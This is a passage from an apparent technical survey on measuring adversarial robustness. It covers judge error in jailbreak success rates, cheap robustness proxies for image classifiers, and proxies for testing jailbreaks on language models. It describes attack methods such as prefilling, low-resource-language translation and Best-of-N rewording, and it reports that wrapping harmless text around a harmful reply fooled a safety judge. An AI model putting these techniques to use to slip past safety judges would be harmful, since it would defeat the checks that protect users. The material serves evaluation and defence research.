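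Even a second try per request would help the team in the invented case. With 300 requests, it should expect model A to give in on both tries for about 0.1 requests and model B for about 7.5, so it could see that only model B's failures are concentrated. Two tries would still miss very rare failures. A model that gives in once in a thousand tries on every request would usually show no failures in this test, yet an attacker with 100 tries would succeed on almost 10% of requests.

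All these calculations assume that tries are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often, and a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests may never allow 100 tries. The team should therefore base the number of tries on its threat model, not on the test software's default.

### How judge errors change the rates

Even if two tests use the same requests, conditions and number of tries, the judge can still distort the comparison. Let $a$ be the true share of successful attacks. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. A flagged reply is either a real success that the judge caught, which happens with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot a$, or a failed attack that it misread, which happens with probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$.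 With one try per request, the expected success rate is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get quite different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. If each system gives 1,000 replies, of which 500 are real successes, those rates imply the following results.

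| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attacks flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 460 | 600 |
| Judge's mistakes | 200 | 200 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but on the second they are mostly false alarms and on the first mostly missed successes. Reporting that a judge is "80% accurate" therefore doesn't establish that its scores are comparable. If the team knows both error rates for each system, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

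$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives 0.5 for both systems, as it should.

False positives do the most damage when models are robust, because there are few real successes to outweigh them. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. If attacks truly succeed on 1% of requests to one model and 3% to another, the expected scores are 5.9% and 7.6%. The second model is three times as vulnerable, but the scores make the two look nearly alike. (Sampling error blurs such small rates further.)

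Differences of this kind occur in practice. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as stories without changing their content. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals. The judge supplied with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original style and 36% of them as stories, while its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. By the formula, a model that answers plainly would score 0.55 on these replies and one that tells stories would score 0.39, even though the harmful content is the same. The worst result came from another judge, WildGuard, which classified every harmful reply as safe once the researchers put harmless text before and after it.

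Changing the judge can reverse which of two commercial models has the higher attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which the success rates with a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, they were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### How reliable the judges are

The most pessimistic evidence is a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The auditors used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 6,642 human labels on a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance. Replies rated at the midpoint or higher counted as harmful, even if their instructions wouldn't have worked.

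The auditors then compared four automatic judges with the human labels on 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy also depended on the model under test. When the auditors sent the requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. On several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

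However, these replies were unusually difficult to judge. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, which takes work to label and teaches little, so the auditors labelled only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. By their counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%, although the text prints the percentages the other way round. The four judges would have done much better on a full set of replies that included the easy refusals. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals that a judge always recognises, and it is right about 55 of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. But the attack success rate depends largely on those 100, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still get that rate badly wrong.

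*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It compares six judges with human labels on one set of 400 replies and another of 330. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The HarmBench judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set, although it did little better than chance in the audit.

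The easy refusals can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, because Mu's second set contains none. But only 73 of its 330 replies were successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The audit also used replies that one judge had already misclassified or was likely to misclassify, and it didn't test JADES. The researchers who built JADES also built the first set and may have had the same idea of success in mind for both, which weakens Mu's numbers. JADES is probably a better choice than a judge that gives one overall verdict, but a developer can't learn from either study how well it would work on a new model under a new attack.

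Judges sometimes disagree because their success criteria differ, not because one of them made a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results with three judges. One attack translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translated the replies back into English. A rule that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a judge model that gives credit for specific, convincing answers counted 2.7%. For Vicuna, 31 of 50 final replies only translated the request back instead of answering it. The rule correctly found no refusal in these replies, but the absence of a refusal is a poor measure of whether an attacker got help.

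Judge errors also add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, it will report a false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries. At the 3.9% that Mu measured for JADES, the figure would be 86%. These figures are too high for a real test, where many replies are plain refusals that judges rarely mistake for successes, but they show why attacks with many tries look better than they are. One attack in the audit, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the spelling of a request and may try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the auditors multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. That correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge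 had passed as safe.

### The case for imperfect comparisons

Beyer and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million replies and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The models in the second comparison were all derived from Mistral 7B, so a developer cannot assume that a judge will treat closely related models alike.

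They nevertheless defend imperfect evaluations on practical grounds. People can't read millions of replies, so only automatic judges work at scale. Language is ambiguous, and no rule for harmful replies will cover every case, so no judge will ever be perfect. Small tests make research faster and keep it open to groups without much computing power, and 50 requests can be enough to establish a large effect. Finally, machine learning has often advanced with poor metrics. Image generators improved quickly even though researchers criticised the standard measure of image quality for disagreeing with human perception.

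The argument from progress is stronger for a research field than for a single decision. A field can correct a mistaken result when later studies fail to repeat it, but a team doesn't retest the checkpoints it has dropped. A large effect also protects against noise but not against a mismatch between the two measurements. The difference between 0.89 and 0.31 was large but still didn't show which attack was better.

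Some evidence suggests that rough comparisons of models can hold when the judge changes. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the three judges disagreed greatly about the eight attacks, but on average across the attacks, each judge rated Llama 2 the most robust model and Vicuna the least. A developer who only wants to rank candidate models may therefore not need as reliable a judge as a researcher who wants to rank attacks. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from three models with large differences between them, and developers usually screen candidates that are much more alike.

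Testing the same model with and without attacks might seem to cancel the judge's errors. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten by jailbreak attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a *resilience gap* of 7.57 percentage points. If the true rates are $a_0$ without attacks and $a_1$ with them, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the formula for judge error gives an expected gap of

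$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_1-a_0).$$

The judge's false positives cancel when one success rate is subtracted from the other, but they still shrink the measured gap. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. If the attack changes the style of the replies, the judge's error rates will probably change too, and the errors will not cancel. Three of the eight models looked safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the judge's behaviour, models that failed to understand the rewritten requests, and models that had learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

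A team can easily remove the other mismatches by giving every candidate the same requests, settings and number of tries, but checking the judge takes human labour. Beyer and colleagues propose that researchers check about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to discover that a judge has failed badly, but too few to find the difference between the two systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60. With 50 harmless replies from each, the judge would raise on average 8 false alarms on one and 15 on the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. To decide between two close finalists, the team would need several hundred labelled replies from each, including some that the judge passed as safe.

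## Cheap proxies for image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers need no judge, so researchers can train thousands of classifiers, attack them all in the same way, and check how well a measurement that takes little compute predicts the result. They have tried this with measurements from before, during and after training. Earlier measurements save more compute because the developer doesn't train the rejected candidates, but they rest on less information about the finished model.

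### One-step and many-step attacks

Two attacks appear in most of these studies. Both use a *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would grow if that pixel became brighter. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) uses the gradient once. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the attacked image is

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The attack changes every pixel by the full amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. A common limit is $\epsilon=8/255$, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the attack brightens the first and third by 8 steps and darkens the second by 8. If the loss were linear, no other change within the limit would raise it more. Real losses curve, so a direction that looks best at the start can turn out to be a poor one.

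*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$\tilde{x}_0=x,\qquad \tilde{x}_{n+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(\tilde{x}_n+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_n),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Twenty steps need twenty gradient computations, while FGSM needs one. APGD is a version that reduces its step size as it runs. Square is a black-box attack that uses no gradients but may try thousands of changes. AutoAttack, a common reference test, combines white-box and black-box attacks.

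### Before training: scores from random weights

In *neural architecture search*, a program searches thousands of possible network designs for a good one. Training and attacking every design would take far too much computation, so researchers have invented *zero-cost proxies*, scores computed from a network's random starting weights. Most need only one batch of images and a single forward and backward pass.

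It may seem odd that an untrained network contains any useful information. Its weights are random, but its design already limits how differently it can respond to different images. Near an image $x_i$, a network behaves almost like a linear function,

$$f(x_i+\delta)\approx f(x_i)+J_i\,\delta,$$

where the *Jacobian* $J_i$ contains the gradient of every output with respect to every pixel. If two images have nearly the same Jacobian, the network treats them in much the same way, and training will have trouble separating them. A proxy called *jacov* correlates the Jacobians for a batch of images with one another and favours networks in which they are nearly unrelated. Another, *nwot*, records which of the network's units each image switches on, as a string of ones and zeros. The codes 1011 and 1010 differ in one place out of four, so those two images would be hard to tell apart, while 1011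 and 0100 differ everywhere.

These two proxies were designed to predict accuracy on unchanged images, not robustness. The size of the Jacobian is more directly related to attacks. By the approximation above, a change $\delta$ moves the output by about $J_i\delta$, which has length at most $\|J_i\|_F\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|J_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. So if a network's Jacobians are small, a slight change to the image can't change its output much. But training may enlarge the Jacobians.

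Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, compared 15 proxies on 6,466 small networks. Each network repeats one small module, and the networks differ only in which of five operations the module uses on each of its six connections. Published datasets already contained each network's proxy scores and its accuracy with and without attacks after ordinary training. The images are tiny, 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 by 16 in ImageNet16-120, a subset of ImageNet with shrunken images.

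Jacov, nwot and simple baselines such as the number of parameters had the highest rank correlations with accuracy under attack, and *zen*, which measures how complicated a function the network can express, had the lowest. The correlations hardly depended on the size of $\epsilon$, but they were lower for PGD than for FGSM, and lower still for APGD. Since the parameter count was among the better proxies, some of the more elaborate scores may largely be measuring the size of the network.

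Lukasik and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from all 15 scores together. They then repeated this with only the most useful proxy. The table gives $R^2$ for networks left out of the fitting, with attacks limited to $\epsilon=1/255$. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

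| Accuracy to predict | CIFAR-10, 15 proxies | CIFAR-10, one proxy | ImageNet16-120, 15 proxies | ImageNet16-120, one proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, a single proxy is enough to predict ordinary accuracy but is almost useless for predicting accuracy under PGD or APGD. A forest with a single input tends to fit noise, so these results may somewhat understate the proxy's predictive power. On ImageNet16-120, the single proxy predicts accuracy under APGD about as well as ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under FGSM is harder to predict. Results therefore don't carry over from one image dataset to another, even for the same 6,466 designs.

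The good predictions in the table also depend on having many networks that somebody has already trained and attacked. The forest learned from more than 5,000 of them, 80% of the total. A developer with a new family of designs would have to train and attack a similar collection first, or rely on a single score.

### Before training: a score derived from a bound

Ordinary training leaves networks with almost no resistance to strong attacks. The usual remedy is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict which network designs would be most robust after adversarial training, without training any of them or attacking any images.

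They begin with a result about the *neural tangent kernel*. This is a matrix with one entry for each pair of images, and the entry is large if the two images would push the network's weights in the same direction during training. Applied to attacked images $\hat{x}$, the result limits the error after $t$ epochs, or passes through the training data:

$$\|y-f_{\theta_t}(\hat{x})\|^2\le \exp(-\hat{\lambda}_{\min}\,t)\;\|y-f_{\theta_0}(\hat{x})\|^2.$$

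Here $\theta_0$ are the starting weights and $\hat{\lambda}_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel for the attacked images. A large eigenvalue means training reduces the error quickly.

Both factors on the right require attacked images, so Feng and colleagues replace them with quantities that they can compute from clean ones. For the starting error, they use the curvature of the loss, which they estimate by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away. In the exponent, they replace $-\hat{\lambda}_{\min}$ with $+\lambda_{\min}$, the eigenvalue for clean images, and they approximate that by the average entry of the kernel. With a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a more robust design, the proxy is

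$$R=-\exp\!\left(\frac{t}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_{\theta_0}(x_i)}{\partial\theta_0^m}\Big(\frac{\partial f_{\theta_0}(x_j)}{\partial\theta_0^m}\Big)^{\!\top}\right)\left\|\frac{l(x+hz^*)-l(x)}{h}\right\|_2.$$

$M$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of images, and $\theta_0^m$ a sample of 50 weights from layer $m$. The function $l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $z^*$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the distance between the two points. With the recommended 11 layers and 25 images, the sum has only 6,875 terms.

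Deriving the score from the bound requires strong assumptions. One is that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is true only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Another is that the gradient points in the direction in which the loss curves most; the curvature can replace the starting error only if this holds. Earlier researchers measured this alignment at 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, where 1 is perfect. Feng and colleagues take the 0.90 as support, but it was measured on trained networks, and the proxy uses untrained ones.

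The change of sign in the exponent is harder to defend. Eigenvalues of this kernel can't be negative, so the change turns a factor that is at most 1 into one that is at least 1. The appendix's justification is that the clean and attacked eigenvalues sum to a certain quantity plus a margin, and therefore move in opposite directions. This follows only if the sum is roughly constant across networks, which the appendix doesn't show. Also, $t$ is supposed to be a number of epochs, but the recommended value is five million, chosen to balance the two factors. The bound may have inspired the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the score ranks real networks correctly, so evidence for the score has to come from experiments.

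On the same 6,466 networks, the score's Kendall rank correlation with accuracy under each of the four attacks was 0.38 at $\epsilon=0.1/255$, so the two measurements put about 69% of pairs of networks in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. However, this $\epsilon$ is a tenth of a brightness step, which is too small a change to store in an ordinary image file. As $\epsilon$ grew, the correlation rose for FGSM, fell slightly for PGD and vanished for APGD and Square. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because the networks had no adversarial training. Strong attacks reduced every network's accuracy to nearly zero, so there was little difference between networks to rank.

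They therefore adversarially trained 223 networks from DARTS, another family of designs, and tested the proxies again. The new score had a correlation of about 0.3, which means it put roughly 65% of pairs in the right order, and it still did better than seven older proxies, including jacov. One of the seven, MGM, consists of the kernel average alone and had the most strongly negative correlation. Ranking networks by MGM in reverse would also have been informative, so part of the new score's success probably comes from using the kernel average in reverse.

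Searching with the score takes little compute. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random DARTS designs in 0.017 GPU days, about 24 minutes on one graphics processor, or 1.5 seconds per design. Earlier methods took between 0.1 and 4 GPU days. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the design with the highest score had 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.59% for the best design from an earlier method and 43.22% for ResNet-18, a standard hand-made network.

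Those numbers come from single runs, and researchers in this field usually report their best design. When Feng and colleagues ran their search twice, the chosen designs averaged 51.98% accuracy under PGD. Designs chosen with nwot averaged 51.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points, so the new score's lead over a much simpler one could easily be due to chance.

The choice of attack can also change how the design ranks. When trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger pictures, the CIFAR-10 winner had the highest accuracy of 11 networks under FGSM, at 32.81%. Under twenty-step PGD it came seventh, with 15.72% against the leader's 24.32%. On full ImageNet it came first under both attacks, but that result covers only one design, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 10.38%.

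The score can also be high for a network that never learns properly, because the starting weights don't show how well training will go. Most of the 100 highest-scoring designs have no *skip connections*, links that let a signal bypass a layer, and deep networks without them are often hard to train.

### During training: fewer epochs and weaker attacks

A developer with enough compute for some training can reduce the amount each run uses instead of skipping training. Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to searching for the most damaging change to each training image. With twenty-step PGD, each image takes 20 gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the weights, so a 16-epoch run needs 336 gradient computations per image, while a one-epoch run with FGSM needs two.

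One-step training can even produce the final model. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started FGSM from a random point near each image. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$ in six minutes, while an earlier fast method had needed ten hours. But FGSM training is less reliable than PGD training, partly because the model can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*.

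*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) used low-compute training only to choose the settings, or *hyper-parameters*, for training that takes more compute. Hyper-parameters include the learning rate and the number of images in each batch. Developers often train on clean images first and on attacked ones afterwards, and the two phases may need different values. Letting the values differ raised the number of combinations in the study from 320 to 2,560 and lowered the smallest achievable error on attacked images by about 5% on average, in relative terms.

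The study covers ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a small network on CIFAR-10. Mendes and colleagues varied up to nine hyper-parameters along with the attack limit, the number of epochs (1 to 16) and the number of attack steps in training (1, 5, 10 or 20). The 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 GPU hours. The table shows how the errors of models trained with fewer steps correlate with those of models trained with 20 steps and otherwise the same settings.

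| Network and images | Attack limit | One step | Five or ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2/255 and 4/255 | above 95% | above 95% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 and 12/255 | above 90% | above 80%, usually above 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 4/255 | around 70% | above 80%, usually above 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 8/255 | as low as 53% | above 80%, usually above 90% |

The weak results for one-step training on SVHN fit other researchers' finding that FGSM training is most likely to fail when the attack limit is large. Five steps seem safer, though they save less time. On ImageNet, one-step training cut training time by a median of 54% compared with twenty steps, five-step training by 42% and ten-step training by 28%. These reductions are smaller than the number of gradient computations suggests, partly because many configurations attacked only some of the training images.

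Each of these correlations compares models trained on weak attacks with different models trained on strong attacks. A high correlation therefore means that settings which work well when training on weak attacks will probably work well when training on strong ones. This doesn't mean that a finished model which withstands FGSM will also withstand PGD, and earlier researchers have used PGD to break models trained with FGSM. The developer should use the best settings from the weak-attack runs to train a new model with twenty steps.

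Mendes and colleagues also tested whether the shortcut speeds up an automatic search. They used taKG, an optimizer that weighs expected information against compute to choose which settings to try next and how much compute to use on them. One version could reduce only the number of epochs, and the other could also reduce the number of attack steps. Both looked up results in the finished dataset instead of training models, so the researchers could repeat every search 20 times. The goal was to minimize the average of the error on clean images and the error on attacked ones.

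On SVHN, taKG with both shortcuts matched the final result of taKG with epochs alone 2.1 times faster. It was also 3.7 times faster than HyperBand, a popular method based on successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst candidates and trains the rest for longer. On CIFAR-10 it needed 22 hours instead of 32, and on ImageNet it was 1.28 times faster than taKG with epochs alone. Reducing only the attack steps, while always training for the full 16 epochs, worked worse than reducing only the epochs, so weak attacks are more useful combined with short training than in place of it.

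The largest gain came on SVHN at $\epsilon=8/255$, where the one-step correlation was lowest, and the smallest on ImageNet, where all correlations were above 95%. The correlation alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much time a proxy will save. An optimizer can learn from early trials which low-compute runs are informative and use five or ten steps where one step is unreliable. A team that fixed the number of steps in advance could not make that adjustment.

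These results cover more realistic images than most research on training-free scores, because one of the three datasets is full ImageNet. But the runs that used the most compute lasted only 16 epochs, and developers often train for much longer. The study also varies the settings of three fixed networks, so a team choosing between network designs can't assume that the same correlations hold.

### After training: attack time against training time

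Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, presents a measure for rejecting vulnerable architectures early, before anyone deploys them. Its name is the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, or TRASH. The measure and the main evidence for it first appeared in Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. It compares the time the developer spends training on one image with the time an attacker needs to make the model mislabel one:

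$$\bar{C}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{t_{\text{train}}}{\mathbb{E}_\theta[T\mid 0<\epsilon\le\epsilon^*]}.$$

The numerator is the total training time divided by the number of training images. In the denominator, $T$ is the *survival time*, the time until an attack succeeds, and $\epsilon^*$ is the largest change the attacker may make. If training takes 1,000 seconds on 50,000 images, $t_{\text{train}}$ is 0.02 seconds. If attacks succeed after 0.005 seconds on average, the score is 4. Meyers and colleagues advise discarding any model with a score above 1, since breaking it takes less time than improving it.

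They estimate the survival time with methods that medical researchers use to predict how long patients live. $S(t)$ is the probability that the model has not failed by time $t$, and the expected survival time is the area under that curve. An *accelerated failure time* model assumes that each property of the network or the attack stretches or shrinks time by a constant factor:

$$S_\theta(t)=S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\phi_\theta(x)}\right),\qquad \phi_\theta(x)=\exp(\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_px_p).$$

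Here $x_1,\dots,x_p$ are the properties, such as the number of layers, the type of attack and the number of epochs, and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_p$ are their fitted effects. If $\phi$ doubles, the model lasts twice as long. After fitting the curve to some trained and attacked networks, a developer can use it to predict the survival of untested configurations.

Meyers and colleagues fitted such models to tens of thousands of experiments on ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, four simple defences and several attacks, including FGSM and ten-step PGD. On held-out CIFAR-10 trials, the version they chose had a concordance of 0.92, meaning it correctly predicted which of two trials would last longer about 92% of the time. Part of that accuracy is probably easy to achieve, because the model's inputs include the type of attack, and some attacks are much slower than others. The study also doesn't check whether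 networks with better TRASH scores do better in a stronger reference test, so the result validates the survival predictions but not TRASH as a proxy.

Every configuration did very badly against FGSM and PGD. ResNet-18 tended to score better than the deeper networks, whose survival time did not rise in proportion to their longer training time. Their extra survival time came mostly from slower predictions, not from greater resistance to attack.

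This last result points to a weakness in the measure. Suppose the developer in the example makes the finished model answer four times more slowly without changing the training time. If the attack spends its time waiting for answers, it now takes 0.02 seconds and the score falls from 4 to 1, although every attack still succeeds. The estimate of survival time also cannot exceed the longest time in the experiment, so the score of a model that no attack broke would depend on how long the tester kept trying.

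Adversarial training is a further problem for this measure because it can make training several times as long. It scores well only if attacks take longer by the same factor. That may be a reasonable way to compare the defender's computation with the attacker's, but a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses under attack would care about robust accuracy, even if training took ten times as long. Meyers and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because of its running time. They also used only MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 images for each attack. Their results are good evidence that simple defences leave ResNets vulnerable on small images, but they don't show whether TRASH would rank adversarially trained candidates correctly.

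The same group, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), extended the method to the choice of hardware in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They found that newer, more powerful processors shortened training, but that the extra money and electricity far outweighed the small gains in accuracy. They also report that image classifiers trained on cheaper processors, sold for running models rather than training them, were more robust even after accounting for the processors' slower clock speed. If other laboratories confirm this, a team should train all its candidate models on the same kind of processor before comparing their scores.

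## Cheap proxies for language models

Researchers have trained thousands of small image classifiers just to attack them, but nobody can do this with chat models, so research on robustness proxies for language models starts from existing models and checkpoints. Some studies replace strong attacks with much weaker ones. Others use results from models that have already been tested, or forecast the results of many attempts from a few.

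### Three proxies and a suite of six attacks

Beyer and colleagues combined six published attacks for their reference test. One puts the harmful request into human-written jailbreak templates, and another mutates and recombines such templates to find ones that work. A third uses another language model to repeatedly reword the request. The other three add a string of text to the request. One finds the string by following gradients, one builds it piece by piece, and one generates it with a model trained to write such strings.

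The six attacks produce 727 candidate prompts per request. Some attacks normally try only their final prompt, but Beyer and colleagues also tried the intermediate ones, which makes the suite stronger. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the 727 prompts worked. Across 300 harmful requests and 33 open models, they made more than seven million attempts.

They compared the suite with three proxies. The simplest sends each harmful request unchanged and takes one reply. In *prefilling*, the tester writes the opening words of a reply agreeing to help and lets the model continue. The third proxy attacks the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text. Embeddings vary smoothly, as pixel values do, so the tester can adjust them with gradients instead of searching through possible wordings. The resulting embeddings usually don't match any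 real text, so no user could type them, but the attack is fast.

The table shows the running times on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

| Test | Time per request | Time for 300 requests | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | about 1 second | 5 minutes | chat only |
| Prefilling | about 1 second | 5 minutes | control over the start of the reply |
| Embedding attack | about 5 seconds | 25 minutes | the model's weights |
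| Suite of six attacks | 1,731 seconds | 144 hours | the model's weights |

Of the three proxies, plain requests came closest to the suite's ranking of the models. Across six model families, their Spearman correlation with the suite was 0.94 and their Kendall correlation 0.83, so they put about 92% of model pairs in the same order as the suite. The other two proxies had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. Among variants of Llama 3 8B that developers had tuned for safety or capability, plain requests again ranked the models at least as well as the other proxies, but their linear correlation with the suite was only 0.62, lower than that of either.

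Beyer and colleagues also tested whether a proxy can help choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for 1 to 300 steps with *circuit breakers*, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins a harmful answer. All three proxies were roughly linearly related to the suite's results. In the text, they report that plain requests ranked the checkpoints much better than the other two proxies did, but in a figure caption they describe the correlations as similar, so the size of any advantage is unclear. For a second method, a form of adversarial training, they had time to test only four checkpoints. Even a perfect ranking of four checkpoints would occur by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence.

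Beyer and colleagues report different correlations in the abstracts of two versions of their paper. The preprint gives a linear correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94, while the version for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, gives 0.86 and 0.97. Both abstracts attribute the numbers to plain requests and embedding attacks together. The 0.94 belongs to plain requests, but the 0.87 probably belongs to the embedding attack, because plain requests fitted a straight line badly across families too, so a team that picks one proxy shouldn't expect both correlations.

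### Why plain requests rank well but predict badly

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while a linear correlation also depends on the distances between them.

| Model | Plain requests | Suite of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
| D | 4% | 90% |
| E | 40% | 99% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the linear correlation is only 0.65. The best straight line predicts a suite result of 54% for model A, 58% for model D and 102% for model E. Nearly all the variation in the plain scores comes from model E, while most of the variation in the suite's results is among the other four. The real data had much the same shape. A curve might predict the suite better than a line, but it would be so steep near zero that a difference of one or two replies would change the prediction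 a lot.

Beyer and colleagues don't explain why plain requests rank models so well. One plausible reason is that attacks only have to strengthen an existing tendency to comply, so they succeed more easily on a model that sometimes complies without them. The proxy and the suite also used the same requests and judges, which probably raised the correlation.

The good rankings required at least 50 requests. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 61% chance of refusing every request in a test of 50, and a 5% chance in a test of 300. In a small test, many fairly robust models therefore score exactly zero, and the proxy can't rank them. Embedding attacks succeed much more often, so they don't have this problem and ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests.

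As models improve, tests with plain requests need larger samples. A model that complies with one request in a thousand would refuse all 300 requests 74% of the time. The team would need about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%. Running them at one second each would take only 50 minutes, but the team would have to find 3,000 different harmful requests. With too few requests, every model may score zero, as all seven did in the tests by Park and colleagues.

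Beyer and colleagues call for further tests because most of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and their suite contained only six attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a test on larger models or on models from 2026. The results might be different for these models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that recent open models that largely resist plain harmful requests are still highly vulnerable to prefilling. If most new models score near 0% on plain requests and near 100% on prefilling, neither proxy can distinguish between them.

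### Predicting from similar models

A developer could also use earlier test results from other models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide evidence that similar models share weaknesses. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and sampled ten replies to each prompt. To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how closely each pair's internal representations matched in which prompts they represented as alike. The prompts that worked best on one model were always a good guide to what worked on the other when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

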